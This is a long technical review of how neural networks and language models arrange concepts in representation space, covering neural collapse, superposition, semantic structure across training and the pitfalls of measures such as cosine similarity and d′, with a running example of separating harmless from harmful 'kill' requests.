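In a language model, the words that can follow each context play much the same role as a table of properties. *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2025) used sentences of the form "The organism that lives in water is", with the name of a plant or animal as the next word. The four items above can serve as the vocabulary and the seven properties as the contexts.

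Let S be a table with a 1 wherever a word follows a context at least once in the training text and a 0 everywhere else. The centred data-sparsity matrix subtracts an average from each entry:

S̃[word, context] = S[word, context] − (share of the vocabulary that can follow the context)

For the context "flies", canary gets 0.75 and every other word gets −0.25. For "moves", the animals get 0.5 and the plants get −0.5. "Grows" fits every word, so its entries become zero. Centring removes the mode that all four items share. The remaining singular values are √3, 1 and 1, and the animal–plant contrast is now the strongest mode, at √3.

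The decomposition is S̃ = UΣVᵀ, where U has a row for each word, V has a row for each context and Σ holds the singular values. Zhao and Thrampoulidis apply the unconstrained features model, with contexts in place of labelled examples. With at least as many dimensions as words, and weight decay shrinking towards zero, the geometry of the trained vectors approaches:

word vectors = UΣ^½, context vectors = VΣ^½

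Both hold, up to overall length and a shared rotation. The formula uses S̃ in place of the final logits, which is exact for symmetric data and, in their experiments, a good approximation for other data.

If the same words can follow two contexts, the contexts have identical entries in S̃ and therefore identical representations, however different their wording. Contexts whose next words partly overlap lie at intermediate angles. In the example, "moves" and "flies" can both precede "canary", and their vectors have a cosine of 0.47. "Moves" and "has roots" have no next word in common, and their vectors point in opposite directions. Among the words, canary has a cosine of −0.07 with salmon and −0.46 with oak. The matrix records only whether a word ever follows a context, so how often it does so doesn't affect the representations in this limit.

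A two-layer transformer trained on these sentences also learned broad contexts before finer ones. It could tell animal and plant contexts apart after 20 passes through the data, and learned finer ones, such as "lives in water", between passes 40 and 200. In larger samples of children's stories and encyclopedia text, single modes rarely had a recognisable meaning, but combinations of the strongest five to seven picked out past-tense verbs, proper names and months. The word vectors of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, also formed meaningful groups.

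This theory differs from a working language model in two ways. The result about timing assumes a squared-error loss, although Zhao and Thrampoulidis saw the same order in experiments with cross-entropy. The theory also assumes that the layer has at least as many dimensions as the vocabulary has tokens, which is false for nearly every real model. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* that Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, has 4,096 dimensions and a vocabulary of more than 128,000 tokens.

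### Too many features for the space

Elhage and colleagues studied this shortage in toy models that compress a list of features x into fewer dimensions and then try to restore it:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of W is the direction of one feature, and b is a list of adjustable constants. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

This last step allows two features to share one dimension if they never occur together. The first feature can have the direction +1 and the second −1. When only the first is active, its readout is 1 and the second's is −1, which the ReLU turns into the correct answer of zero. The two would cancel if both were active, but that never happens. So the toy models tend to place mutually exclusive features opposite each other. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) calculates that as two features that share a dimension become rarer,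 a readout with a ReLU recovers nearly all the variation in each, while the best linear readout recovers only half.

Placing features in opposite directions is the closest thing to repulsion in the toy models, but it depends on which features occur together, not on which are easy to confuse. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) gives marine biology and abstract algebra as topics that could share dimensions because they rarely appear in the same text, and calls this incidental interference. In structural interference, concepts such as the days of the week share a subspace because the relations between them matter. Harmful and harmless requests could fit both descriptions. A request can't be both harmful and harmless, so those two features could take opposite directions, while a shared topic keeps the requests' full representations close. The two "kill" requests at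 (3, 1) and (3, −1) are arranged this way.

Features that often occur together end up at right angles or, when space is short, side by side. If space is shorter still, the network merges two such features, a and b, by storing their common part, (a + b)/√2, and dropping their difference, (a − b)/√2. Elhage and colleagues saw this with three correlated pairs of features in two dimensions. When all the features were rare, the six directions formed a hexagon with each pair side by side. As the features became more frequent, each pair gradually collapsed into one direction. This is the worst outcome for near neighbours, because the network drops the only part that tells them apart.

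### Interference can help

In the 2022 account, interference is mostly noise that the network has to filter out. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, argue that interference is often useful when the data is realistic. They trained the same kind of network on text from Wikipedia. Each of the 1.6 million training samples covers 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs and records only which of 10,000 common words occur there, using a one or a zero for each word (a "bag of words"). The network compresses these 10,000 values into m numbers and then reconstructs the original values.

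The reconstruction of word i is:

f̂_i = ReLU( ‖w_i‖² f_i + Σ_{j≠i} (w_i·w_j) f_j + b_i )

Here f_i is 1 if word i occurs and 0 otherwise, and w_i is the word's direction. The first term is the word's own signal. The sum is the interference from the other words in the sample, each weighted by how much its direction overlaps with w_i.

If "Christmas" and "December" tend to occur together, overlapping directions are useful because the presence of one word is evidence for the other. When "Christmas" is the only word in the input, the network reconstructs it at 0.2 instead of 1. In real passages, "December" and other related words supply much of the rest, and interference from other words improved the reconstruction in 81% of the test samples that contained "Christmas". If related words appear without "Christmas", the negative constant b_i and the ReLU prevent a false positive. The effect is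 more extreme for "Beatles", which the network could hardly reconstruct alone but recovered over half of its variation in context.

Without the ReLU, the best solution projects the data onto its m principal components, the directions along which the data vary most. If the data, once centred, vary only along those m directions, the interference on word i equals (1 − ‖w_i‖²)f_i, exactly the amount missing from the word's own signal. Text is close enough to this condition for the effect to matter, because a few broad topics explain much of the co-occurrence between words. In the 2022 toy models, correlations linked only small sets of features, so a few directions could not capture most of the variation.

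Weight decay strengthens the effect because it penalizes large weights. Filtering out interference requires a direction of about unit length for every word, so the squared weights sum to about 10,000 in this case. Projecting the data onto m components requires a sum of only m, which is 200 in the smallest network the researchers showed. At this width, words formed clear clusters such as sports, verbs and proper names. The clusters weakened at a width of 800 and came back when the researchers added weight decay, which is standard in training language models.

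The researchers isolated the role of width with 12 artificial features that imitate the months, each active most often alongside its neighbours in the calendar. With fewer than six dimensions, the network arranged the features in a circle in calendar order, as a linear network did. From six dimensions, it switched to arranging them in opposite pairs and relied on the ReLU. Six is the smallest width that gives each pair its own dimension. With 12 dimensions, every feature had a direction at right angles to the rest, and the weights no longer reflected the calendar.

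With real words, the network width at which related concepts move apart varies by group. In Prieto and colleagues' network with 1,000 dimensions, the months formed a circle, and a linear readout recovered 98% of their variation even though no two months were at right angles. As the researchers widened the network, the months became nearly orthogonal while the Roman numerals from I to X still lay in order. A network may therefore keep some groups of related concepts closer together than others within the same layer.

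A network can place a concept near related ones before it represents the concept well enough to distinguish it from them. Even words that the network reconstructed poorly, recovering less than 30% of their variation, landed in the right clusters. In the narrowest network, medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology formed separate groups within a larger science cluster, although the network could only partly reconstruct many of the individual words.

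A network's geometry can mirror its task even when the inputs are uncorrelated. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to say which of two American cities lies further north, south, east or west, and no pair of cities appeared more than once. The network still arranged the cities as a map, and a linear probe explained 98% of the variation in the coordinates of held-out cities. Keeping only the directions that represented coordinates lowered the network's accuracy from 98% to 93%, while removing just those directions lowered it to 22%. Nearby cities stayed close because they have similar answers, as one would expect from Saxe's theory.

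### The same arrangement from different starting points

If the data determine the geometry, networks that start from different random weights should arrive at similar arrangements. Stevinson and colleagues tested this on classifiers that compressed seven classes into two dimensions, comparing 45 pairs of networks for each kind of data. With uncorrelated inputs, the arrangement varied widely between networks. When they linked inputs in pairs, the directions of linked classes ended up at right angles to each other, but the rest of the arrangement still varied. When they linked all the inputs in a ring, every network put the classes in the same circular order.

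The right angles are a reason not to assume that correlated inputs always draw representations together. The same correlation can favour closeness or separation, depending on what the network has to output. The word network has to output both "Christmas" and "December", so an overlap between them helps. In the classifier, which has to choose the single class with the most evidence, an overlap between two classes that are often active together would cause errors.

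Stevinson and colleagues then trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer before the output. When this layer had two dimensions for the ten classes, the pattern of cosines between class vectors was almost identical across training runs, with a correlation of 0.99, and cat lay closer to dog than to most other classes. With ten dimensions, the classes spread out to an average absolute cosine of 0.12, close to the 0.11 of a simplex ETF, the equally spaced arrangement of neural collapse. The data still shaped the remaining differences between pairs, which had a correlation of 0.80 across runs.

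The best evidence from a language-model design comes from *World Modeling in Transformers*, in which Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) studied a transformer trained on random taxi routes through Manhattan. Each token is a turn such as "N" or "SW". They averaged the model's representations to find a direction for each of 4,516 intersections. Most of the variation among these directions fitted into 244 of the model's 1,600 dimensions, and each direction was on average 48 degrees from its nearest neighbour.

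The researchers grouped the intersections by which moves are legal there. For 91% of intersections, the direction was more similar to the average of its own group than to that of any of the other 103 groups. The data-sparsity matrix predicts this pattern, because intersections with the same legal moves have the same possible next tokens. The match is not complete, because a model that only had to predict the next token could merge such intersections entirely. The taxi model has to keep them apart to predict later turns, and they were separable enough for a classifier to identify the current intersection with at least 90% accuracy for nearly all of them.

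In this model, closeness also limits the damage from mistakes. Sometimes the direction for a wrong intersection becomes the most active. When the next turn was still legal, the wrong direction had a median cosine of 0.65 with the right one, and the two intersections typically had the same legal moves. In one group of cases that led to an illegal turn, the median cosine was 0.38, and the intersections shared only about a third of their legal moves. An arrangement like this protects a model when neighbouring concepts call for the same action. It would not protect a model that confused a request about killing a process with one about killing a person, because those requests call for opposite actions.

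### When closeness causes errors

Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, studied what happens when confusion between neighbouring concepts does matter. Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, sometimes attach a property to the wrong object. For example, a model shown a red square and a green circle may report a red circle. People make the same error when they see a scene only briefly.

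The researchers worked with three open models: Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL2.5 and Gemma 3. For each of 36 combinations of colour and shape, they averaged the representations of images with that object and removed what all the images had in common. The resulting vectors reflected the objects' colours and shapes. The vector for a red square was more similar to the vector for a red triangle or a blue square than to one for an object that shared neither its colour nor its shape. Overlap between vectors correlated strongly with the models' errors.

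They also checked that the models use these vectors. In photographs, they replaced the representation's component along one colour's vector with an equal component along another's. The models then reported the new colour in 85 to 96% of trials, and one described a red rose as blue. Changing an object's colour and shape together worked less often, in 78% of trials for Qwen, 75% for Gemma and only 36% for InternVL, where success also required the other objects in the image to stay the same.

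These experiments show that the vectors affect what a model reports. Overlap is still only correlated with blended objects, and similar objects are also easier to confuse for other reasons, such as shared visual details. A direct test would reduce the overlap and count the errors again. According to Savietto and colleagues, representing "red" in the same way for every shape lets a model recognise red objects it has never seen, but the shared direction also makes it easier to attach "red" to the wrong object.

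### Replies from the other side

Supporters of the separation view can answer that related concepts stay close only because layers have too few dimensions. The months stopped forming a circle when the network had enough dimensions, and the classes in Stevinson and colleagues' experiment were at right angles when there was one dimension for each class. This is a fair reading of the toy experiments but a weak argument about language models, which have far more concepts than dimensions. Weight decay also reduces the number of dimensions a layer uses. In an image classifier with 384 dimensions, raising weight decay cut the number that carried 95% of the variation from 29 to 6, fewer than the nine needed for ten equally spaced classes.

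A better argument for the view that networks push related concepts apart is that closeness may be a passing stage of training. In the four-item example, oak was 2.6 times as far from canary as salmon was early in training, but only 1.2 times as far at the end. Beckmann and colleagues found that the angles between intersections widened during training, and that the grouping by legal moves strengthened early and then weakened. Testing this argument properly would require studies that follow both geometries through training.

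The two views are also closer mathematically than they appear, because Saxe and colleagues' theory predicts equal spacing when the outputs have nothing in common, as with a classifier's labels. If every item in the table of living things kept only the property unique to it, all four singular values would equal 1. The network would then learn every distinction at once and put every pair of items the same distance apart, which after centring is a simplex ETF. The dispute is about how much a language model's outputs overlap, and training can change that. For example, a model trained to answer one "kill" request and refuse the other has to produce different words from the start of each reply.

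Zhao and Thrampoulidis's formula even produces repulsion in one case. In the four-word example, "flies" allows only "canary", "swims" allows only "salmon" and "has bark" allows only "oak", yet "flies" ends up further from "swims" (a distance of 1.41) than from "has bark" (1.26). The vectors for "canary" and "salmon" share their animal part, so a context's vector has to move a long way along the direction that separates them to favour one over the other. Related contexts can therefore end up further apart than unrelated ones if they require different but similar next words.

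## Which view fits, and at what stage of training

The two views predict different end states. In the first, concepts with different labels end up equally far apart, while in the second, concepts that are similar in the data stay close together. Several researchers have tracked the geometry through training to see which end state networks approach, both in small networks with known hidden structure and in language models.

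### Why long contexts have almost nothing in common

In Zhao and Thrampoulidis's theory, two contexts stay close when the same words can follow both. This requires contexts to recur with different continuations. For example, "San Francisco is famous for its" may be followed by "skyscrapers" in one document and "beaches" in another, and those words also follow descriptions of other cities. But a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion three-token contexts, and even a large training run covers only a few trillion tokens. Many short contexts recur because text is repetitive, but a context of several hundred tokens almost never does.

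When a context occurs only once in the training data, its label is "one-hot", with a 1 for the word that came next and a 0 for every other word. If two such contexts have different next words, their labels don't overlap, so neural collapse theory predicts that their representations end up as far apart as those of any other such pair, whatever the contexts mean. Yet language models do learn meaning. For example, after "Mary broke the", they give high probability to words for rigid, inanimate objects. Zhao and colleagues asked how such structure can arise if the labels don't contain it.

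### Three artificial languages

They trained small transformers on three artificial languages. Each input has hidden attributes and one correct output:

- **Colours and shapes:** An input consists of a unique number, a shade of red or blue, and a variant of a circle, square, triangle or star. The output names the colour and shape, so "768, dark red, small circle" gives "red circle". The language has 800 inputs and 8 outputs.
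- **A fixed sentence pattern:** Subjects and verbs each have ten hidden classes. Together, the two classes determine which of 100 classes the object comes from, much as "the cat devoured the" suggests tuna rather than a cookie. Some verb classes are much more common than others.
- **A branching grammar:** Brackets give each string a tree structure. The last token must belong to the same hidden category as one particular earlier token, and the tree determines which one.

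As far as the loss is concerned, "red circle" has no more in common with "red square" than with "blue star".

The researchers tracked the geometry with representational similarity analysis. They computed the inner product of the last-layer representations for every pair of training inputs, which gives a matrix of similarities. They then correlated its entries with those of two hypothetical matrices: a semantic matrix, which counts the attributes two inputs share, and a collapsed matrix, which records only whether their outputs match.

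| Pair of inputs | Semantic matrix | Collapsed matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Two red circles | 2 | 1 |
| Red circle and red square | 1 | 0 |
| Red circle and blue circle | 1 | 0 |
| Red circle and blue star | 0 | 0 |

The two matrices are correlated, at 0.71 in this language, because pairs with the same output score highest in both. A fully collapsed network would therefore still seem quite semantic. To rule this out, Zhao and colleagues repeated the analysis using only pairs with different outputs. Under full collapse, all of these pairs would be equally similar, leaving no semantic signal.

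### Semantic structure comes first and then fades

In the language of colours and shapes, the correlation with the semantic matrix peaked early and came close to 1 in some networks. It was high after 30 passes through the data and much lower after 10,000, while the correlation with the collapsed matrix kept rising. The correlation with the semantic matrix also rose and fell for pairs with different outputs.

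The largest networks matched the semantic matrix best early in training and the collapsed matrix best at the end. They had enough dimensions to space all eight outputs equally, but they still grouped related inputs first. This counts against the argument that related concepts stay close only because a layer has too few dimensions.

The other two languages showed the same order, but the transition was less complete. With the fixed sentence pattern, related inputs were still somewhat similar after 10,000 passes. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the uneven frequencies of the verb classes, which also change the predicted end state. With the branching grammar, the semantic structure peaked later and was still faintly visible at the end, especially in networks with 8 or 16 dimensions. Spacing that language's 16 outputs equally takes 15 dimensions, so lack of space explains the result for 8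 dimensions but not for 16. The researchers suggest that the harder grammar may itself favour a simpler, grouped arrangement.

Collapse was generally strongest near the output. In the language of colours and shapes, earlier layers could keep their semantic structure even as the last layer lost it, so whether a network has separated two concepts can depend on the layer examined.

### How shared tokens cause the early grouping

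Zhao and colleagues reproduced the rise and fall in a much simpler model, the spherical bag-of-words model. It adds up one learned vector for each token in the input, scales the sum to length one and classifies the result:

probabilities = softmax(W · Hx/‖Hx‖)

Here x marks which tokens are present, H contains their vectors, and W contains the class vectors. The researchers fixed the class vectors in a simplex ETF for the proofs.

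Their first theorem describes one step of training from a start at which the model gives all outputs roughly equal probability. Apart from a small error, an input of class y moves in the direction

w_y + m Σ_c s_yc w_c

where m is the number of inputs per class and s_yc is the number of attributes that classes y and c share. With five inputs per class, a red circle moves towards its own class vector with a weight of 11. It also moves towards each of the four classes that share its colour or shape with a weight of 5, and the other three classes have no weight. This happens because all red inputs contain the token "red", so any change to that token's vector moves them together.

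The formula gives a cosine of 0.40 between the movements of a red circle and a red square, and −0.70 between those of a red circle and a blue star. In the collapsed state, both cosines would be −0.14.

The second theorem describes the end of training: if the model reaches the lowest possible loss, its representations form a simplex ETF. This is possible because each input contains a unique number, and training can adjust that number's vector without moving any other input, which cancels the grouping caused by the shared tokens. The proof also depends on scaling the sum to length one, which stands in for the normalisation step at the end of a transformer. Without this scaling, the model keeps its semantic structure even when training has converged.

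This may not apply to language models, mainly because these networks were trained on every input up to 10,000 times, whereas a language model is usually trained on most of its text only once or a few times. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that fresh data could change both the theory and the results. They also point out that the first few tokens of a document form short contexts that recur, and that overlap between the words that follow them may help semantic structure form.

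### Fine structure that survives collapse

An earlier experiment seems to contradict the finding that semantic structure fades. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five arbitrary pairs, such as aeroplanes with dogs and cats with ships. The representations of a ResNet trained on the five labels collapsed into five clusters by the usual measures, but each cluster contained two smaller ones that matched the original classes.

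The researchers split each cluster in two with an algorithm that did not use the original labels, then trained a linear classifier on the result. The classifier identified the ten original classes in new images with 93% accuracy, about as well as a network of the same design trained on all ten labels. The smaller clusters were still visible after 1,000 passes through the data.

The order was the same as in the artificial languages. Images of the same original class came together first, and the merged classes came together later. When the researchers instead randomly split every class into two labels, the network began to form ten clusters before the twenty that matched the labels.

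An unfinished transition would explain both studies' results, since real networks level off before full collapse. The differences within each merged class were also small compared with the distances between the five clusters. But a permanent plateau would look the same after 1,000 passes, so the experiment can't rule one out. The effect appeared in ResNet and DenseNet but not in VGG, and its strength varied with the learning rate and weight decay.

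The surviving structure is least useful for telling near neighbours apart. Yang and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-100's 20 official groups of similar things. Its representations of bicycles overlapped with those of motorcycles, and crabs overlapped with lobsters. Buses and trains stayed separate from bicycles, although they had the same label. The network mostly preserved differences between things that already looked different, so a distinction between near neighbours is more likely to need its own labels.

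### Language breaks the conditions for collapse

Wu and Papyan (2024), in *Linguistic Collapse*, treated each possible next token as a class and trained 230 small language models on synthetic children's stories. The models had between 3.4 and 205 million parameters. The usual conditions for neural collapse all fail in this setting:

- **Few classes:** The stories use 29,233 different tokens, but the models had at most 1,024 dimensions.
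- **Balanced classes:** A token occurred about 16,000 times on average, with a standard deviation of more than 32,000.
- **Consistent labels:** The same context can have several continuations. "Once upon a time" opens over half of the stories, and a comma follows it only three-quarters of the time.
- **Training past zero error:** The models went through the data between one and ten times and never came close to predicting every token.

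The models still moved part of the way towards collapse. One measure compares the variation within two classes with the squared distance between their means:

(σ_a² + σ_b²) / (2‖μ_a − μ_b‖²)

A low value means the classes are far apart relative to their spread. Wu and Papyan used a version that gives more weight to pairs with close means. Its value fell as models grew, more with width than with depth, and models with lower values predicted new text better.

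The angles between class means were less regular. Their average cosine fell to about 0.001 in larger models, but the cosines varied more from pair to pair, which suggests the remaining overlap was concentrated in certain pairs.

The average cosine is hard to interpret because, as *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (Abrahao, 2026) points out, it is always −1/(K − 1) for K vectors of equal length once researchers subtract the overall mean. Suppose four concepts form two pairs that point in opposite directions, and the two concepts in each pair coincide. The average cosine is −1/3, the same as in a regular tetrahedron, although the network can't distinguish the concepts within either pair. How much the cosine varies from pair to pair is therefore much better evidence about near neighbours than the average.

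Wu and Papyan compared 21 models of one design that differed only in the order of their training data, to separate the effect of geometry from that of size. Differences in how evenly the class means were spread accounted for 49% of the variation in loss on new text. This is a correlation in one small design, so it doesn't show that spreading the means more evenly would improve a model.

Abrahao studied 14 larger models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families and divided the variation in their representations into three parts. Differences between ten broad categories of next token made up 4 to 12% in all but one model, and differences between tokens of the same category made up 4 to 13%. The third part, variation between contexts that precede the same token, usually made up 79 to 91%. Under full collapse, it would be zero.

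Abrahao argues that much of the variation within categories is information the model needs. For a category with two tokens, a and b, he proved that

D ≥ 16·q̄(1 − q̄)·I / R²

D is the spread of the context representations, q̄ is the average probability of a rather than b, and R is an upper limit on the distance between the class vectors of a and b. I measures how much information the context gives about which of the two comes next. If a and b are equally common and the context almost determines which comes next, I is close to 0.69 and D must be at least about 2.8/R². If the context gives no information, the minimum for D is zero and the representations may coincide.

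The underlying inequality sets a minimum for the variance of the gap between the two logits, and it held in all 286 token pairs that Abrahao tested. The variance was typically 21 times the minimum, so the formula does not accurately predict the exact amount of separation. It does rank pairs well, with a rank correlation of 0.94 between the variance and the information from context.

### What checkpoints of open models show

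Some developers publish checkpoints, copies of a model saved at successive points in training. Abrahao used them to track the share of variation that lies between broad categories. The table shows the results for OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI.

| Training tokens so far | Share of variation between categories |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% |
| 1 billion | 20.1% |
| 21 billion | 8.3% |
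| 1.3 trillion | 12.4% |
| 4 trillion | 10.8% |

Broad categories appeared quickly and then weakened, as they did in the artificial languages, but here they partly recovered. The same pattern appeared in four of the six Pythia models tested. Pythia 1B showed no recovery, and Abrahao doesn't know why. This is good evidence against assuming that language models lose all their semantic structure if they train for long enough.

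Other studies of Pythia help show when particular distinctions appear. In *Learning to Read Out* (2026), probes on Pythia 1B first detected 35 categories of words between steps 128 and 2,000 of the model's 143,000 training steps. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) reports that Pythia's learning of word forms levelled off between 1 and 10 billion tokens, but that its representations of individual words settled only after 100 billion, about a third of the way through training. The late settling is only indirect evidence that fine distinctions come late, because a representation can keep changing without separating from its neighbours.

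Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, measured when the loss pushes on a concept. They fitted a probe for each of 12 linguistic concepts, such as part of speech, and calculated what share of the loss's gradient lay along the probe's directions. They compared this share with the share for random directions and subtracted the result for a control probe trained on random labels.

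The first peak in this pressure came before the probe's steepest improvement for 11 of the 12 concepts in Pythia 410M and 9 of the 12 in Pythia 1B. But this order depends on how the timing of the pressure is defined. The step at which half of the total pressure had accumulated came before the steepest improvement for only 4 concepts in each model. About 45% of the curves for individual layers had more than one peak, so the loss can push on a concept again long after a probe can detect it.

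A model's behaviour can lag well behind what a probe can detect in its activations. In Pythia 410M, a probe for whether the next verb should be singular or plural improved fastest around step 300, but the model's grammatical judgements improved fastest around step 1,400.

Some evidence doesn't fit a simple move from broad to fine distinctions. *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual* (2025) found that a model's features first responded to particular tokens and only later to abstract concepts. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) reports a similar shift in Pythia and OLMo, from suffixes and irregular plurals to more abstract grammatical functions. These results are compatible with the others if distinctions visible in a single token come early and those that depend on context come later. A model could then distinguish "process" from "person" long before it represents one request as harmful and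 the other as harmless.

### Do better models spread similar contexts apart?

*On the Predictive Power of Representation Dispersion in Language Models* (Li, Livescu and colleagues, 2025) measures dispersion, the average cosine distance (one minus the cosine similarity) between representations of different texts. It compares dispersion with perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text. A model with a perplexity of 20 is as uncertain as if it were choosing between 20 equally likely tokens.

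The researchers sorted 100,000 passages by perplexity and measured how spread out the passages were within groups of similar perplexity. Passages that a model predicted well were more spread out. This held for Llama, Gemma, Mistral, Phi and Qwen models, and in Llama 3.2 1B the link was stronger in deeper layers.

They also ran one of the most direct tests of near neighbours over the course of training. They collected 500 groups of 100 Wikipedia passages, where every passage in a group led into the same ten-token phrase. As Llama 3.2 1B trained, the passages within each group moved further apart. This is surprising if only the next token matters, because all the passages in a group have the same next token.

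But the groups also moved away from each other, and the study doesn't report whether distances within groups grew faster than distances between them. Cosine distance can also rise without any change in what distinguishes two inputs. Suppose the two "kill" requests start at (10, 1) and (10, −1) and end at (3, 1) and (3, −1). Their cosine distance grows from 0.02 to 0.20, although only the first coordinate, which they share, has changed. The experiment shows that similar contexts spread out, but it is weak evidence that training specifically separates similar contexts.

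Li and colleagues then rewarded dispersion directly by adding a "push-away" term to the usual loss:

total loss = cross-entropy − λ × average cosine distance

Here λ sets the strength of the push. When GPT-2 small was trained on Wikipedia text, the extra term lowered perplexity after 1,000 steps from 111.3 to 108.2 at one learning rate and from 83.0 to 82.0 at another. A second experiment trained on Wikipedia and computer code, and pushed only the two kinds of text away from each other. This lowered perplexity on Wikipedia by more, from 175.7 to 150.2 in the best case. These runs were very short, and the largest gains came from separating text from code, which are not easily confused. The experiments did not test whether pushing easily confused concepts apart would help.

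### What to expect of a production model

A production language model violates the same conditions as Wu and Papyan's small ones, so its concepts should remain far from equally spaced. The evidence suggests that broad categories form early and partly persist, while finer distinctions that depend on context develop later. The claim about finer distinctions is based more on theory and small networks than on direct measurements of near neighbours.

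How far pretraining separates two similar concepts should depend on how much the difference between them helps predict the text that follows. The difference between the two "kill" requests helps a great deal, because one usually leads to computer commands and the other to very different text. Pretraining does little to separate concepts when the difference rarely affects the following words, even if it matters a lot to people. Later training on refusals can separate them further.

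## How separation is measured, and how the measures mislead

Two clusters of representations can look nearly identical by one measure and almost perfectly separate by another. Much of the disagreement about separation arises because studies use different measures and compare their results with different baselines.

### Distance and spread

Suppose a model represents requests about killing a process around the point 10c − 0.5u, and requests about killing a person around 10c + 0.5u. Here c is a direction of length one for what the requests share, and u is a direction at right angles to it for harmfulness. Each cluster is bell-shaped, with a standard deviation of 0.25 along u. The cosine similarity of the two averages is

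(10² − 0.5²) / (10² + 0.5²) = 99.75 / 100.25 ≈ 0.995

By this measure the two kinds of request are almost the same. The ratio of distance to spread, familiar from the table of three imaginary networks, has the name d′ (pronounced "d-prime"):

d′ = |μ₁ − μ₂| / σ = 1 / 0.25 = 4

For bell-shaped clusters of equal spread, d′ determines how well a linear classifier can do. Let Φ(x) be the share of a bell curve that lies below x standard deviations. The best threshold classifies a share Φ(d′/2) of the requests correctly, and AUROC is Φ(d′/√2). With a d′ of 4, these are 97.7% and 0.998. The table shows how each measure changes if training doubles the distance between the averages and leaves the spread unchanged.

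| Measure | Averages 1 apart | Averages 2 apart |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.995 | 0.980 |
| Cosine after subtracting the overall average | −1 | −1 |
| d′ | 4 | 8 |
| Best accuracy | 97.7% | 99.997% |
| AUROC | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| Bhattacharyya distance | 2 | 8 |

Cosine similarity hardly changes because the shared part, 10c, dominates both vectors. Subtracting the overall average removes that part and turns the cosine into −1, so a study of the same model can report that the vectors are nearly identical or exactly opposite, depending on whether it subtracts the average. For two well-separated concepts, AUROC is already so close to 1 that it can't show whether training has moved them further apart.

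In many dimensions, d′ also depends on the direction of measurement. Suppose two clusters have averages 1 apart along the first coordinate, and within each cluster the two coordinates each have a spread of 1 and have a correlation of 0.9. Along the line between the averages, d′ is 1 and AUROC is 0.76. A better probe uses the second coordinate to cancel most of the noise in the first, which raises d′ to 1/√(1 − 0.9²), or about 2.3, and AUROC to 0.95. A difference-in-means direction can therefore understate how separable two concepts are.

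The Bhattacharyya distance takes the shape of the clusters into account. For two Gaussian (bell-shaped) clusters with covariances Σ₁ and Σ₂, whose average is Σ, it is

D = ⅛(μ₁ − μ₂)ᵀΣ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₂) + ½ ln[ det Σ / √(det Σ₁ · det Σ₂) ]

The first term is d′²/8, with d′ measured along the best direction. The second is zero when the clusters have the same covariance, so the "kill" requests have a distance of 16/8 = 2. Overlap is measured by e^(−D), which ranges from 1 for identical clusters down to 0. When both clusters are equally common, half of e^(−D) is an upper limit on the best classifier's error rate. Here the limit is 6.8% and the actual error rate is 2.3%.

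The second term of the Bhattacharyya distance matters when two concepts have the same average but different spreads. For example, if their standard deviations in one dimension are 0.25 and 1, d′ is zero and a linear probe has an AUROC of 0.5, but the Bhattacharyya distance is 0.38. A classifier that checks how far a point lies from the centre could do better than guessing.

Manifold capacity measures how separable a set of concepts is. Each concept is treated as a manifold, the region that its examples occupy. If every concept is labelled "plus" or "minus" at random, the capacity is roughly the largest number of concepts per dimension for which a flat boundary can usually separate the pluses from the minuses. The limit is two per dimension for single points, and it falls as the regions grow wider or extend in more directions. Because capacity is one number for the whole set, it doesn't show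 which pairs of concepts lie close together.

*Neural Representational Geometry of Concepts in Large Language Models* applies a related theory of learning concepts from a few examples to Llama 3 8B and finds that the relevant geometry varies between layers. *Representational Geometry Reveals How Context Structures Concept Spaces in Language Models* treats concepts as clouds of points in six families of models and finds that the surrounding text moves each concept differently, so a distance measured in one kind of sentence may not hold in another.

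A linear probe with 4,096 inputs can fit almost any labelling of 4,000 examples, including a random one, so its accuracy on its training data is no evidence that the network separates the labelled concepts.

### Right angles are the default

High cosine similarity can hide a clear distinction, and low cosine similarity can suggest one where there is only chance. The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√d. Its average size, ignoring the sign, is about

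√(2/(πd))

Finding that two concepts lie nearly at right angles is no evidence that training pushed them apart, because random directions in a large layer are also nearly at right angles. In a layer with 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions has an average absolute value of 0.012. Even the most similar pair among 1,000 random directions usually has a cosine below 0.08.

The same baseline can show that two "nearly orthogonal" directions are related. In GPT-OSS, the harmfulness and refusal directions have a cosine of 0.16, roughly ten times the size expected by chance in a layer of a few thousand dimensions.

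Real representations rarely use all their dimensions equally, which raises the cosine expected by chance. In Beckmann and colleagues' taxi model, most of the variation lies in 244 of the 1,600 dimensions. If that variation were even, random directions within those 244 dimensions would have an average absolute cosine of 0.05, compared with 0.02 for the full 1,600. Shuffling the model's own vectors gives a safer baseline because it preserves how unevenly they fill the space.

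### The dispute over categories

A claim about categories such as "animal" and "mammal" led to a dispute over what counts as more than chance. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) studied the vectors that a model's output layer holds for each token. They first "whitened" these vectors, transforming them so that they vary equally in all directions. They then estimated a vector for each of more than 900 categories in WordNet, a database that arranges nouns in a hierarchy from general to specific.

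Their argument starts from steering. Adding the animal vector to a representation should make animal words more likely without favouring mammals over birds. They proved that this requires

ℓ_animal · (ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal) = 0

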